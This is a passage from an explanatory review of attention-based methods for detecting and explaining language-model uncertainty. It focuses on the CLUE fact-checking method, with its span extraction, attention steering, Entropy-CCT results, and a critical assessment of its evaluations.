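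These results are good evidence that certain attention weights help predict unreliable answers. They do not show whether those weights also identify the input words responsible, because RAUQ uses only the weights between tokens of the answer. Leaving out the weights on the prompt improved an earlier detector, Attention Score, from 0.069 to 0.101 for Llama.

Some other detectors use attention to the prompt. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe SAT Probe as looking for low attention to words that restrict the answer, such as a date the answer must match. Lookback Lens uses a classifier trained on how attention divides between the prompt and the answer. With training data from the same task, it did better than RAUQ (0.495 against 0.432 over ten datasets), but its score fell to 0.166 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. These methods also predict errors instead of identifying their causes. Low attention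 to a date may signal a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the date made the model uncertain.

### Explaining uncertain verdicts with text spans

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method meant to identify the parts of the input that make a language model uncertain. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy over these three verdicts, which is at most 1.10 nats.

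CLUE then looks for related spans, or short stretches of text, in the claim and the evidence:

1. It selects the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the model's answer.
2. It scores each pair of tokens from two different texts by averaging the head's weights in both directions. In a model that reads from left to right, one of the two weights is always zero, so this halves the other.
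3. A clustering algorithm groups tokens with strong links, and neighbouring tokens in a group become a span.
4. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

The fact-checking model receives the three highest-scored pairs with their labels and writes a verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. For instance, if one study reports that a treatment works and another finds no effect, the explanation can include that conflict instead of only a percentage.

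A second version also steers the model's attention while the model writes. In 100 selected heads, it multiplies the weights on all tokens outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1. If the spans had 20% of a head's attention before this change, they would have about 96% after it.

CLUE uses different criteria to select the heads for steering and the head that supplies the spans. To choose the 100 steering heads, the researchers switched off each head in turn and measured how much the entropy changed over 300 examples. The head that supplies the spans is the one most important to the answer. A span that strongly supports the verdict could therefore score higher than one that makes the verdict uncertain. The information about conflict comes from GPT-4o's labels, not from the attention weights.

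The spans can also be incomplete or vague, such as "D" for "vitamin D". A manual check found such spans in 35 of 150 pairs. GPT-4o labelled 86% of the pairs correctly, and 13 of its 21 mistakes appeared in the final explanations.

### Testing the explanations with inserted words

To test whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues adapted the Correlational Counterfactual Test into Entropy-CCT. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured the absolute change in entropy, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. They did this 12 times for each of 600 examples per dataset. Entropy-CCT is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the word, so it is positive if explanations more often mention the words that change the entropy most.

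The comparison was with prompting alone, where the model had to find the important spans itself. HealthVer contains health claims, and DRUID contains claims closer to everyday fact-checking:

| Dataset and model | Prompting alone | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
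| DRUID, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved on prompting in every case, but the correlations are small. Even with a correlation of 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. The steered version's correlation was significantly above zero in four of the six cases. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results because they treat all 7,200 insertions per dataset as independent, although each example supplies 12 of them.

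The advantage over prompting was also smaller in two other experiments on HealthVer. When Qwen received three pieces of evidence instead of two, prompting alone scored 0.08 and the steered version scored 0.13. With a DeepSeek reasoning model, the scores were 0.12 and 0.18.

Like the 2018 noise test, Entropy-CCT ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation can score well by mentioning words that made the model more certain. The test also uses random adjectives and adverbs rather than the conflicting spans that CLUE is supposed to identify.

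The human evaluation is weaker evidence for CLUE than it appears. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from prompting and one from each version of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset, and 68% of the time for overall quality. Random rankings would put CLUE first about 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.97 for prompting and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE.

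CLUE is therefore some evidence that giving a model labelled spans makes its explanations reflect its uncertainty slightly better. It doesn't show that attention is a good way to find those spans, because Sun and colleagues compared CLUE only with prompting, and not with spans from a gradient method or random spans with the same labels. A natural alternative is to rank the spans by the gradient of the entropy over the three verdicts. Researchers could then compare the methods by deleting spans and measuring the change in entropy.
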